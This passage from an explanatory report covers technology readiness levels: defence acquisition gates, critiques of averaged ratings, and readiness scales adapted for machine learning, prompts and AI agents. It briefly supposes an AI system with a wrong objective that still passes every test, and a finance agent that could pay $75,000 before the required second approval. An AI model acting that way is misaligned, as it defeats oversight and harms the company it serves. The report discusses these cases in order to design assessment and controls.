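The official must still ensure that there is enough information to justify starting full development and that the plans for reaching production are sound. The official must also sign a written record of the decision, send it to the defence committees in Congress within 15 days, and keep records of the reasons for the decision. The committees can ask for an explanation and the underlying documents, and they may have to do so to find out that a programme started with immature technology. If the basis for the decision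 changes, the programme manager must report the change immediately, and the official may withdraw approval.

### Rapid programmes and the dispute over speed

The Pentagon also has a faster route for buying weapons, the middle tier of acquisition, meant for prototypes and equipment that can be completed within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies. Nine programmes that began with several immature technologies had made limited progress in maturing them. GAO examined eight programmes on the route and found that seven still had immature technologies. Some programmes were finishing without producing anything that troops could use.

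Pentagon policy did not clearly require these programmes to begin with mature technology. GAO recommended that the Pentagon either make this a clear requirement or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

The argument for looser gates is mostly about time. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and in April 2025 the president ordered the Pentagon to put more emphasis on speed and flexibility. GAO itself warned in 1999 that a weapon can take so long to develop that its technology is obsolete before production. Waiting for a technology to mature adds to that time, and using an existing one instead may mean giving up performance. When a new weapon ejection system for the Virginia class failed to mature as expected, the Navy accepted an existing one. Since military laboratories usually stop paying at about level 5, a strict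 gate at level 6 or 7 could also leave a promising technology with no budget. A prototyping programme exists partly to find out whether something works, so it seems odd to require evidence that it works before the programme starts.

GAO argues that mature technology makes a programme fast. It wants the Pentagon to build a first version from parts that already work, get it to the troops, and add newer technology in later versions. Meanwhile, laboratories can mature the difficult parts. A failed test there is normal and does not hold up an entire weapon. In 1999 GAO cited an estimate by industry experts that solving technology problems before product development saves ten times as much as correcting them afterwards.

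GAO's figures for the rapid programmes support part of this reply, since they show that immature technologies often stay immature on a route meant to take five years. But the count of 18 out of 40 does not show whether the other 22 delivered sooner. The studies of slippage cannot answer that question either, because they measure time only from the start of a programme. Troops wait 14 years for a technology that spends ten years in a laboratory and then four in a punctual programme, but only ten if a programme takes it on at once and delivers it five years late. GAO's approach is faster overall only if the laboratory work goes more quickly or the first version is useful enough without the new technology.

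An official could also respond to a low rating by approving the programme with a longer schedule. Dubos and colleagues calculated that a spacecraft programme at level 6 has about an even chance of finishing on time if 30 per cent is added to its schedule, and about a one in five risk of finishing late if 43 per cent is added. They assumed that slippage follows a bell curve because they had too few programmes to test whether it does. They also acknowledged that extra time costs money, and that many programmes may be unable to afford a large margin.

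## What a single readiness number leaves out

Dubos and colleagues needed one number per programme to compare spacecraft programmes, so they averaged the ratings of each programme's components. Managers also want a single number, because nobody can take in a hundred separate ratings at a gate review. Engineers have long complained that combining the ratings loses information. They also complain that readiness levels leave some things out entirely, such as how hard the remaining work will be. People have proposed fixes for most of these problems, usually another scale.

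### Averages and the minimum rule

Readiness levels form an *ordinal* scale, which means that the numbers show only the order of the levels. Level 6 is higher than level 3 and lower than level 9, but the definitions do not make the step from 3 to 6 as large as the step from 6 to 9. NASA could have labelled the nine levels 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 81 without changing what any of them means, but an average of several levels would depend on which labels were used.

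Suppose one system has parts at levels 9 and 3, while another has two parts at level 6.

| Labels | Mean of {9, 3} | Mean of {6, 6} | Lowest of {9, 3} | Lowest of {6, 6} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Squared | 45 | 36 | 9 | 36 |
| Square roots | 2.37 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.45 |

The two systems' means tie with the usual labels. Squaring the labels gives the first system the higher mean, and taking their square roots gives it to the second, although nobody has run a new test on either. Under the minimum rule, the second system always ranks higher, because no relabelling that keeps the levels in order can change which part is lowest. The minimum rule also fits how machines fail. A radio with an excellent antenna and no working power supply does not transmit, but an average would let the antenna's high score offset the power supply's low one.

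The curve that Dubos and colleagues drew could hold despite this objection. An average of arbitrary labels can rise and fall with delays, and whether it does is an empirical question. The objection matters more when somebody uses an average to approve a system, because a high average can come from parts that were never in doubt.

Some people who use the minimum rule at work are dissatisfied with it too. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, interviewed 19 employees of NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google, and sorted their complaints into 15 challenges. A Raytheon director liked that the rule draws a manager's attention to the parts that need money. But an engineering manager at BP described a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, with new valves that nobody had tested under the sea. The valves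 were at level 3, so the whole preventer was rated level 3, which alarmed senior management. The manager said a test in a pressure chamber could have moved the valves to level 5 quickly and with little effort.

The minimum rule also gives the same answer for a system with one part at level 3 as for a system with a hundred such parts. Counting the parts at each level shows that difference without any arithmetic on the labels. BP gave its managers a bar chart of these counts for a project with more than 500 components, and marked each component as low, medium or high in difficulty. It was the most sophisticated display of ratings the researchers found at the seven organisations. A Bombardier engineer told them that the company generates lists of levels and then uses them "listlessly".

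Another dispute is over how to rate a proven system after a small change. Under NASA's handbook, a part gets level 9 only if an identical unit has worked in the same configuration and environment. An identical unit in a different configuration drops to level 5. This implies that replacing one small part of a proven vehicle with something less mature lowers the whole vehicle's rating, but NASA staff told the researchers they were still debating whether it should.

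### Parts that fail together

Practitioners rank integration as the most critical challenge in using the readiness scale. *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (2016), by Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, asked users of the scale to pick the most and least critical challenges in each of 15 sets of five. A challenge's score is the number of times a respondent picked it as most critical minus the number of times they picked it as least critical, and can range from −5 to 5. Among the 113 people who completed the exercise, integration averaged 1.83 and the maturity of interfaces, the places where two components meet, averaged 1.47. The difficulty of displaying the ratings had the lowest average, −2.67.

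The survey is biased toward systems engineers, whose job is to make parts work together, because the researchers recruited mainly through INCOSE, a society for that profession. They reached about 5,370 of its members and also posted the survey online, but got only 190 responses. In *Technology readiness levels* (2020), Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues combined the interviews with the survey and again concluded that users worry most about the complexity of whole systems, even though researchers had already published remedies.

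The best-known remedy is the *integration readiness level*, a separate scale for rating each connection between two technologies, which comes from a group at the Stevens Institute of Technology. In *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009) point to NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter to show why it is needed. Engineers had evaluated two of the orbiter's technologies separately, and neither was immature by itself, but one used metric units and the other used English units, and the mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

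| Level | What the developers can show about the connection |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have identified the medium that will join the two technologies |
| 2 | The technologies can influence each other through it |
| 3 | They can exchange data that both can interpret |
| 4 | There is a check that the data received is the data sent |
| 5 | At least one of them can start, manage and end the connection |
| 6 | They can translate and structure the information, and label its units |
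| 7 | The connection meets its requirements, such as speed and reliability |
| 8 | It works in a demonstration of the whole system |
| 9 | It has worked on real missions |

A team using this table on the Orbiter would have had to ask about units before claiming level 6. Sauser and colleagues cite an earlier study that applied the levels to the Orbiter, the Ariane 5 rocket and two cases from the Hubble Space Telescope, and found that the levels would have exposed the weak integration. That is encouraging, although the researchers already knew where to look. The definitions also suit exchanges of data better than they suit heat, vibration or weight. In the coastguard's camera, for example, the cooler and the detector could each reach level 6, and the picture could still be blurred because the cooler shakes the detector.

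The group then combines both kinds of rating into a *system readiness level*. It divides every level by 9, so that all the values lie between 0 and 1. For each technology *i* it calculates

SRLᵢ = (IRLᵢ₁ × TRL₁ + IRLᵢ₂ × TRL₂ + … + IRLᵢₙ × TRLₙ) ÷ mᵢ

Here TRL is a technology's readiness level, IRL is the integration level between two technologies, and *n* is the number of technologies. A technology's integration with itself counts as 1, and a pair with no connection counts as 0. The divisor *mᵢ* is the number of connections technology *i* has, including the one to itself. The system's score is the unweighted average of the SRLᵢ values.

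*The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (Kujawski, 2010) works through a system of three technologies, called A, B and C here. A is at level 9, and B and C are at level 6. The connection between A and B is only at integration level 1, the connection between B and C is at level 7, and A and C are not connected.

| Technology | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1 × 1 + 0.11 × 0.67) ÷ 2 | 0.54 |
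| B | (0.11 × 1 + 1 × 0.67 + 0.78 × 0.67) ÷ 3 | 0.43 |
| C | (0.78 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.67) ÷ 2 | 0.59 |
| System | (0.54 + 0.43 + 0.59) ÷ 3 | 0.52 |

Sauser and colleagues match bands of scores to the phases of a weapons programme. A score of 0.52 corresponds to the phase in which developers are still reducing technical risk, 0.60 to 0.79 to full development, and 0.90 or more to systems in service.

Kujawski, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, first objected that the formula multiplies and averages ordinal labels, so the result depends on which numbers are arbitrarily assigned to the labels. When he then added a fully mature connection between A and C, the system's score rose to 0.58, although A and B were no closer to working together. C's own score rose from 0.59 to 0.73, which is higher than C's readiness level divided by 9 (0.67).

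The averaging is more misleading in larger systems. Suppose ten technologies are connected in a row, all at level 9, and every connection is fully integrated except the middle one, which is at level 1. The two technologies beside that connection score 0.70 and the other eight score 1, so the system scores 0.94. That score counts as ready for service under the bands above, even though the system's two halves cannot exchange data.

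Sauser and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They compared their measure to a student's grade point average and warned that the scores of different systems cannot be compared. They also told managers to look at the separate scores as well as the average. In their own example, a Navy system of 20 technologies with made-up ratings, the overall score was 0.76, but one technology at level 9 scored only 0.58 because both of its connections were at level 5. That score is useful, but a manager could have learned the same thing by reading the two 5s. Kujawski's alternatives show the levels directly. One is a table that counts the technologies and connections at each level. The other is a pair of minimums, which for the system of A, B and C would be (6, 1) and so would include the 1 that its manager needs to see.

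Forbes, Volkert and colleagues (2009), from the Navy and the contractor Northrop Grumman, described applying the measure to the equipment modules of the Littoral Combat Ship to monitor their development and plan the insertion of new technology. When Kujawski sent Sauser his criticisms, Sauser replied that the measure was working well for all its customers and offered to put Kujawski in touch with them, but Kujawski says he never received the contact details. John Deere's engineers considered the measure for one of their projects but gave up when, as they told Olechowski and colleagues, the mathematics "didn't work".

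McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, tried to fix the idea by changing the arithmetic. They listed four properties that a system measure should have, and found that tropical algebra, which replaces addition with taking a minimum, has all four. They left it to later research to determine whether this approach could produce a usable measure. Such a measure would probably bring back the problem with BP's valves, since one lagging part would again set the score.

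The integration levels seem useful as a checklist, but the combined score doesn't seem worth keeping. There is also a case for having no separate integration scale. Olechowski and colleagues describe a proposal by Jimenez and Mavris to include integration in the definition of each readiness level, on the grounds that a technology is not ready if it cannot work with the technologies around it. GAO took much the same position in its disagreement with the Army over level 7.

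### How hard the remaining work is

The coastguard hoped to take its detection software from level 4 to level 6 in a year, but another technology with the same rating might need twenty years to reach use. A product designer at Google described this problem to Olechowski and colleagues in consumer electronics, where a new model often follows within 12 months but a new component can take two or three years. The designer called the company's way of picking technologies for future products "pretty haphazard".

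NASA's John Mankins published detailed definitions of the nine readiness levels in 1995. His *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)* (1998) proposed a companion scale of five steps, each with a probability that a normal research effort will succeed. One of his running examples is a radio device that has to work at a new frequency.

| Step | Chance of success | The new radio frequency |
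|---|---|---|
| I | About 99% | Lies between frequencies that existing devices use |
| II | About 90% | Lies well outside them, but similar devices should manage it |
| III | About 80% | Differs by a factor of about five and needs new devices |
| IV | About 50% | Differs by factors of ten and needs new devices, new physics and new supporting parts |
| V | 10 to 20% | (No example; needs a fundamental breakthrough) |

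A manager can also use the steps to decide how many approaches to fund. One is enough at step I, and at least two are probably necessary at step III. If two approaches each have an 80 per cent chance of success and fail independently, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Step IV takes four or five approaches to reach similar odds. In practice the approaches often share a weakness, so the odds are lower.

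A later scale, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, takes into account what the developers have done before. *Using the Advancement Degree of Difficulty (AD2)* (Bilbro, 2008) gives it nine levels, with higher levels indicating greater risk. Level 1 is an existing item that needs minor changes at most, with a risk of 0 per cent. Level 5 is a new development that resembles the team's earlier work in all critical areas (40 per cent), and level 9 is outside all existing experience (90 per cent). To choose a level, assessors go through the work breakdown structure and ask whether the team has the people, skills, tools and facilities for design, manufacturing, software, testing and operations. Two teams could therefore correctly give the same technology different scores, because the remaining effort depends on who is doing the work.

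Both scales give managers something they need that readiness levels lack, but their percentages deserve less trust. Mankins gives no data for his, and Bilbro's rise in steps of ten except for one jump from 50 to 70, which looks like a convention. Anyone with good records could check the percentages, for example by finding technologies that assessors had put at step III and seeing whether about 80 per cent succeeded. IEEE TEMS's *Predicting the Efforts to Progress on the TRL Scale* similarly recommends that users of a scoring table for estimating effort calibrate it for their own sector with data from past projects.

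Few organisations seem to do anything like this. Seventeen years after Mankins's paper, NASA staff told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency had no standard way to estimate the effort needed to reach the next level. Of the seven organisations, only Alstom used an estimate of the likelihood of progress. Its innovation team plotted each technology's chance of technical success against its commercial value, with the readiness level as one of the inputs.

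### Manufacturing and human use

A technology can reach level 7 as a prototype that skilled technicians built by hand. If the coastguard wants forty cameras, it also needs to know whether anyone can make the detector's new material in quantity, at consistent quality and an affordable price. The Department of Defense rates this on a separate scale of ten *manufacturing readiness levels*, which GAO reprints in its guide. At level 4 the developers can produce the technology in a laboratory, at level 8 a pilot line works well enough for low-rate production to begin, and at level 10 the factory runs at full rate.

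On 1 August 2025 the Department of Defense also adopted *human readiness levels*, a scale that tracks whether a system is ready for safe and effective human use (*DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025). The scale came from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, which published it as a standard in 2021. It is meant to reveal problems of weight, layout and form while designers can still fix them cheaply. The department's example is Army software for directing artillery. The engineer in charge of its human factors studies where soldiers struggle with the program, so that they can concentrate on their job instead of memorising what the buttons do.

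The department wants human readiness to rise in step with technology readiness, so a gap between the two is a warning. If the coastguard's software reached level 6 but tired crews kept missing its marks on the screen, the human rating should reveal a problem that the technology rating would not. The new scale also partly covers harm, which the nine technology levels omit, though it deals mainly with harm to users rather than bystanders.

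Besides these two, Sauser and colleagues list scales for design, software, operations and capability, and one for the habitability of bases on other planets. Each covers a real subject that someone might forget, but each also takes time to fill in and gives assessors more definitions to argue about. A manager with six ratings will be tempted to average them, which brings back the problem with {9, 3} and {6, 6}.

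A new scale probably helps a decision if a low rating on it would make someone act differently. Manufacturing readiness meets that condition for a buyer about to order hundreds of copies, but not for a laboratory that will only ever build one telescope. Human readiness matters a great deal for a crowded cockpit display but very little for a part buried in an engine. Beyond this kind of reasoning, there is little evidence on whether new scales help decisions. Sauser and colleagues conceded in 2009 that people were devising readiness metrics faster than anyone was validating them, and that concentrating on a few numbers can distract managers from other important problems.

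### Who chooses the number

The people who apply these scales often have a stake in the result. An engineering manager at John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that whoever favours a technology will "inevitably" rate it higher than everybody else. Sometimes only the technology's lead engineer knows it well enough to rate it. The researchers list several reasons why such a person might rate it generously, including optimism, competition for resources, a wish to avoid scrutiny and an awareness of how much money has already been spent. GAO found similar optimism in many of the programmes it audited.

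Money can also depend on the rating. *Transition Maturity Framework (TMaF)* (Zides, Youngbull and colleagues, 2024) matches the Pentagon's research budgets to readiness levels. Basic research covers levels 1 and 2, applied research covers 3 to 5, advanced technology development covers 4 to 6, and advanced components and prototypes cover 6 and 7. A team at level 5 that wants prototype money therefore has a reason to find that it has reached 6, while a team that prefers to stay in the laboratory has a reason to find that it hasn't. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme also used the levels to decide who could apply for some of its grants. According to 75 of the 167 usable responses in the survey by Tomaschek and colleagues, customers required the levels. These arrangements give people a motive to shade their ratings, but none of these studies measured how often they do.

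Honest raters disagree as well, because words such as "demonstrated" and "validated" can be interpreted differently. A risk manager at Bombardier described review meetings at which one engineer asks for a physical test and another thinks a simulation is enough. The definitions also do not specify what level a technology has reached if it passes some tests and fails others, or whether it must work in the worst case or only in normal use. GAO adds that results vary because scientists, programme managers and systems engineers each view readiness from the perspective of their own profession.

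It is hard to tell how large the disagreement is, because neither the interviews nor the survey measured it directly by having several people rate the same technology independently. Survey respondents ranked subjectivity ninth and the imprecision of the scale sixth among the 15 challenges, but they differed widely on both. Many of them do the rating themselves, so they may not be the best judges of their own bias.

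Independent assessors are the usual remedy for bias. To fix vague wording, a John Deere manager wanted criteria written for each industry and even each type of product. More specific criteria should help raters agree, but they also make it harder to compare levels across products, which is the reason for having a common scale. Alstom's divisions already use at least three versions of the levels, so a 6 in one division may not mean the same as a 6 in another. A company could reduce this problem by keeping the nine general definitions and adding a written list of the tests each product must pass to reach each level.

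### The number and the evidence behind it

Defenders of readiness levels can accept most of these criticisms, because they see the number as only a summary and the file of evidence behind it as the product of an assessment. MITRE's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* calls the levels a shorthand that people must supplement with expert judgement, and lists the supporting information that each level requires. Even level 1 requires published research, with references to who did the work, where and when. GAO similarly says that a good assessment gives people a basis for discussing the risks realistically.

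This answers several of the complaints well. A file can record that two components have never run together, that the valves need only a session in a pressure chamber, or that the assessors disagreed about a simulation, without reducing any of this to a number from 1 to 9. A later reader with a different purpose can also reassess the tests.

But that answer works only if someone reads the file. Budget categories and gates refer to the number, and a busy official can approve a programme because it scored a 6 without asking how the score was reached. If assessments reliably led to better decisions, one might also expect programmes that hold them to do better. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study by Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi that found no significant correlation between holding a formal assessment and either system quality or programme performance. This result doesn't support the defenders,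 though officials may order formal assessments mostly for the riskier programmes, which could hide a benefit.

An organisation's response to a low rating is a fair test of whether it uses its evidence. At BP, a project team that wants to pass a gate with an immature technology must submit a report and collect 15 signatures, including those of engineers, independent verifiers and vice presidents. Olechowski and colleagues found no formal procedure for such cases at the other organisations they visited, although technologies there commonly reached a gate below the required level.

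## Readiness scales written for machine learning and AI agents

Many of the complaints about readiness levels are more serious for machine learning. A trained model can pass a demonstration and then fail on inputs unlike its training data, and its developers may change it every few weeks. Researchers have therefore rewritten the scale for AI many times, with versions for combat systems, clinical software, public bodies and chatbot prompts. Each version is meant to fix a particular fault, but few have much evidence beyond worked examples.

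### Fixing the scope of the claim

In 2020 Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo adapted NASA's nine levels for AI Watch, a European Commission project that monitored the development of AI. According to Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, the adaptation keeps NASA's progression from the laboratory to real operation, but a system in a regulated field also needs official certification to reach level 8. The 2020 study's main addition was a chart that plots readiness against generality, the range of things a technology is supposed to do.

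Self-driving cars show how to read such a chart. In 2020 ordinary motorists already used systems that steered along a motorway while the driver watched the road, so this narrow capability belongs at level 9. Driverless taxis belong a level or two lower, because they were only starting to carry passengers in a few carefully mapped districts. No car could drive itself everywhere in all weather, so the most general capability belongs near the bottom of the scale. Virtual assistants were also less ready the more general they were. Millions of phones and speakers could set a timer or play a song on request, but an assistant that could hold an open-ended conversation and carry out requests its designers had not foreseen was still a research project.

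The study found this trade-off across AI, with only narrow applications reaching high readiness. To interpret a claim like "self-driving cars are at level 7", readers therefore need to know which kind of self-driving it refers to.

The 2020 scores are now out of date, especially for virtual assistants. General-purpose language models converse, translate, summarise and write programs for the public, and businesses have begun to let agents built on them update records and carry out parts of a workflow. A broad technology is therefore no longer necessarily immature. But the success of these models has made scope more important, because working well as a general chatbot does not show that a model can do any particular job. A hospital might build a tool on a famous model and assume that the tool is nearly as mature as the model. The scale developed by Vasquez and colleagues rules out this assumption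 by specifying that a project does not inherit the maturity of the ready-made components it uses.

### Projects that go backwards

NASA's levels suit a technology that advances steadily and then stops changing. Machine learning projects often skip steps, and they return to earlier ones when the data turn out to be poor or the world changes. In *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) criticize the common practice of releasing a model to users straight after a research test. They propose an alternative scale with ten levels, numbered 0 to 9.

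| Level | Main work | What the review covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reading, mathematics and ideas, sometimes with no data yet | The research leader checks the reasoning |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Fellow researchers check the experiments |
| 2. Proof of principle | Tests in simulation or on public datasets, and a formal list of requirements | Whether reproducible results support the earlier claims |
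| 3. System development | Prototype-quality code | Engineers join the panel and check the software and documentation |
| 4. Proof of concept | A trial application using real data | Usefulness, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5. Capability | The model becomes one module of a larger application | Whether the team has finished the checks it planned at level 2, and whether everyone agrees on the product's requirements |
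| 6. Application development | Product-quality code, tested on altered and unfamiliar inputs | Code, ethics and compliance with the law |
| 7. Integration | Connection to existing systems, with tests of critical scenarios | Data flows, tests and ethics |
| 8. Mission-ready | The final system under expected conditions, including trial runs on live data | Every requirement, before a panel representing everyone with a stake |
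| 9. Deployment | Real use, with monitoring for changes in the data and in performance | The same questions again at regular intervals |

Each level ends in a gated review. One supervisor is enough to review an idea at level 0, but by level 8 the panel includes people from every group the product affects. The researchers want the level 5 review to be difficult to pass, because passing it commits the organisation to paying for a product.

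Expectations for code and testing change with the level too. At level 1, researchers accept hacky code and discourage full testing, since most early ideas will be dropped. By level 8, the team may run the model in "shadow mode", where it processes live data but nobody acts on its output.

Each technology has a record card that stays with it through the levels. The card lists the data sources and their versions, the assumptions behind the results and any ethical concerns, and a longer document in the organisation's internal wiki gives more detail. An engineer who joins at level 6 can then find out that an impressive result at level 2 came from synthetic images. Defenders of readiness levels say the file of evidence matters more than the number, and the card presents that evidence in a short, readable form.

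Lavin and colleagues call a return to an earlier level a *switchback*. A team may go back after discovering, for example, a flaw in the method that needs more research. A review panel may also send a project back, most often from level 8 to level 7 for tests that nobody had thought of. Other switchbacks are built into the process. The definition of level 9 requires any change to a component of the deployed system to go back to level 7 or earlier, although elsewhere the paper describes the built-in switchback from level 9 as a return to level 4. They also warn against sending a project back to a level it never went through. One of their examples, a recycling app, began at level 4 with an existing vision model, and a team that starts there may not have the skills to do the basic research it skipped.

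One of their use cases began with pure geometry at levels 0 and 1, where the researchers found that a certain curved mathematical space arranges unlabelled data into hierarchies by itself. At level 2 they tested this on synthetic data and found that it could pick out unusual images. By level 5 they had two applications in mind, finding defects in metal surfaces and helping pathologists look for cancer in slides of brain tissue. The reviews at levels 3 to 5 showed that users would need confidence scores and some way of interpreting the results. They also showed that pathologists might give the model mainly the slides they found hardest, so the data in use would drift away from the training data.

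The applications took different paths at level 6. The metal inspection product was deployed, but the images differed so much between sites that the balance between false alarms and missed defects shifted. The team added a check for this to its automatic tests. The medical project continued product work while researchers went back to clinicians for advice on processing the data. A pharmaceutical company then took over the tool to build it into its own software.

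The story makes the reviews look useful, but it comes from the people who designed the method. The paper calls the method "proven" but does not compare projects that used it with similar projects that did not, or count failures after deployment. A team could plausibly have missed the problem with difficult slides without a formal review, but a good pathologist on the team might also have spotted it.

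### Five conditions besides a demonstration

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that a military AI system could reach level 7, where a prototype works in the field, and still fail on inputs outside its training data. Ordinary readiness ratings also don't cover whether operators understand the system. Browne and Bailey propose five criteria, all of which a system should meet before full deployment.

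- *Alignment*: the system's objectives, behaviour and outputs match the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that commanders have set.
- *Justified confidence*: tests across many conditions, including hostile ones, give good reason to expect reliable performance.
- *Governance*: named people are accountable, somebody monitors the system and can shut it down, and the contract gives the military the rights it needs to inspect and update the model.
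- *Data readiness*: the training and test data cover the conditions of use. A drone's vision system that has seen only summer landscapes would rate poorly for winter.
- *Human readiness*: operators have trained with the system, know its limits and neither trust it blindly nor ignore it.

Browne and Bailey do not give numerical thresholds for these gates. A system that invents facts in 10 per cent of trials would count as unready, but they leave the acceptable rate to be decided for each mission, because an error that is tolerable in a recommendation may be intolerable in a weapon. A commander with an urgent need could also deploy a system that only partly met one criterion, provided the shortfall was known and somebody had a plan to limit the damage. They suggest that a low score on alignment or confidence should sometimes stop deployment, but do not specify when. This leaves a programme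 under pressure plenty of room to argue for deployment. They want an independent team to do the assessment, partly because developers tend to be optimistic.

Alignment is the hardest of the five to rate. Browne and Bailey concede that what counts as aligned enough is "partly a normative judgment", and suggest that a system could pass if extensive testing finds no violation of certain constraints. This works for a constraint that somebody can write down. For example, a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, must not attack inside a no-strike zone. Testers can simulate hundreds of approaches to such zones and count the violations, but they would still need to decide how many trials are enough. If 300 independent and realistic trials produce no violations, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, which may be far too high for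 a weapon.

The rest of the definition is much harder to test, because a system could have the wrong objective and still behave well in every trial. Commanders may also have conflicting aims, such as a quick attack and a very low risk to civilians, and somebody then has to decide which aim the system should be aligned with. The criteria also overlap, because Browne and Bailey deal with invented facts under both alignment and justified confidence. The assessors of the two criteria might both penalise the same fault, or each might leave it to the other.

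Under this definition of alignment, two independent assessors could not yet expect to agree on a rating. Alignment is a useful heading for a list of tests, but to turn it into a rating, a programme would have to write down the constraints, the number and kind of trials, and the name of the person who settles conflicts between goals. The programme should probably then call the result "compliance with these constraints", which is a narrower claim.

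The five criteria come from an earlier paper by Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*. According to Vasquez and colleagues, defence experts interviewed for that paper thought the ordinary readiness levels were an ineffective measure for AI. The paper also found that commercially mature systems, at level 9 on the ordinary scale, could score as low as 1 on the new nine-level scale. However, Browne and colleagues scored hypothetical systems, whose weaknesses they could choose, so their results show that a mature system can fail badly on the new criteria but not how many real products would.

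### Language models as assessors

In a paper published in August 2026, Vasquez and colleagues tried using language models instead of expert panels, to avoid the panels' cost and disagreements. They first needed a scale that a model could apply to a written project description, because Lavin's reviews depend on internal documents that outsiders rarely see.

The scale has nine levels, which depend mainly on where the developers have tested the system. Work with no experiments is at level 1, work tested on public benchmarks is at level 3, work validated on real data from the intended use is at level 5, and work in a live pilot is at level 7. Level 9 requires sustained operation with monitoring for changes in the data, so a project that has launched without any monitoring stays at level 8.

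Caps can then lower the result. They come from a 2019 model by Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer, who replaced the manufacturing questions in an older assessment tool with questions about data. There are six subjects: the specification of the task, the existence of the data, the quality of the data, the legality of using them, the availability of expert knowledge, and the choice and tuning of the algorithm. A serious gap in any of these limits the project to level 4 and a lesser gap limits it to level 6. A system in a regulated field cannot get above level 7 without certification. The final rating follows the minimum rule:

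rating = lowest of (test level, six subject caps, regulatory cap)

In RAIL, the program that applies the scale, one language model finds the most realistic test in the description and proposes a level. Six others each look for gaps in one subject, without seeing one another's answers, and must quote the passage that justifies any cap they put on the level. Ordinary code then takes the lowest of the proposed level and the caps. A final model, the "chief expert", reviews everything and can lower the rating but not raise it, so a persuasive description cannot lead it to remove a cap.

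The researchers tested this on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution, mostly about robotics and computer vision. They compared the panel with a single model that rated each thesis in one go. Both used Qwen3 32B for all the rating.

| Scale | Rated by | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's levels | Single model | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| AI Watch adaptation | Single model | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
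| Unified scale | Single model | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
| Unified scale | Panel | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

With the AI Watch definitions, the single model rated six of the ten theses at level 7, defined as a prototype in real operation. One of those six had reconstructed the shape of a single object with a real camera. The model rated it 7 even though its own output described one object as not much evidence of generality.

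When both used the unified scale, the panel and the single model gave the same rating to eight theses, and the panel rated the other two lower. One of those two was about detecting tomatoes. The panel's data-quality model found a sentence in Spanish stating that the real images used for validation were not balanced between classes, and capped the thesis at level 4. The single model missed that sentence and rated the thesis 5. Dividing the work therefore seems to help a model detect problems stated openly in the text, although it takes about six times as long (131 seconds per thesis instead of 22).

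The test cannot show that the panel's ratings are correct, because no experts rated the theses. Vasquez and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to have shown where the methods agree and how they reach their answers. Their view that the AI Watch ratings were inflated rests on the reasonable assumption that student projects seldom get close to deployment. But avoiding inflation doesn't show that a method is accurate, since a method that gave every thesis a 1 would also avoid it. They also describe an earlier assistant, by Betancourt and colleagues, that was compared with experts. It matched their ratings exactly for four of eight real prototypes and came within one level for another three, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

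A deeper problem is that authors can get a higher rating by leaving out gaps. A model may impose a cap only if the description mentions a gap, so the tomato thesis fell from level 5 to level 4 because its author disclosed one. This may do little harm in a survey of old theses, whose authors didn't know a program would rate them, but it would matter a great deal if companies wrote the descriptions and money depended on the ratings.

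### Scales for prompts and agents

A language model's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the written instructions a company gives it before a user types anything. In *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)*, Guinard (2026) argues that companies now depend on prompts but have no shared way of deciding whether one is ready, and proposes a nine-level scale for them. At level 1, somebody has defined the task and checked that the model can attempt it. Level 4 requires tests against known correct answers, level 7 requires resistance to attacks, and level 9 means large-scale use with continuous monitoring.

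To reach a level, a prompt needs a minimum overall score and a minimum on each of five dimensions: reliability, robustness, compliance and safety, governance, and cost. In Guinard's example, level 4 requires at least 60 for compliance and safety, and the prompt scores 62. With a 59 it would miss level 4 however high its other scores were, whereas an average could hide the shortfall. Guinard reports no test of the levels and leaves open how to set the thresholds for different fields.

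AI agents add a further problem because they can act on their mistakes. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) describes a hypothetical finance agent that is asked to pay a supplier $75,000 at a company that requires a second approval above $50,000. The agent knows the supplier, has the right bank details and can fill in the payment correctly, so it would do well on a test of ability. But it is ready for the job only if something blocks the payment until the approval arrives and keeps a record of doing so.

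CAGE-1 rates an agent on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the quality of the documents it retrieves, its memory, its use of tools, human oversight and its behaviour when something goes wrong. Each gets a score from 0 to 4:

| Score | State of the control |
|---|---|
| 0 | Absent or unknown |
| 1 | Depends on a person checking |
| 2 | Written down but not consistently automated |
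| 3 | Enforced by the software while the agent runs |
| 4 | Enforced, monitored and recorded well enough to replay the decision |

Sure calls for at least a 3 on every high-risk dimension before an agent goes into production. A separate set of deployment levels, also from 0 to 4, describes how much the agent is allowed to do rather than how ready it is. At level 1 it can look things up and summarise them, at level 2 it can prepare actions for a person to approve, and at level 3 it can carry out limited actions itself. A company might keep a thoroughly proven agent at level 1 permanently because it only needs summaries.

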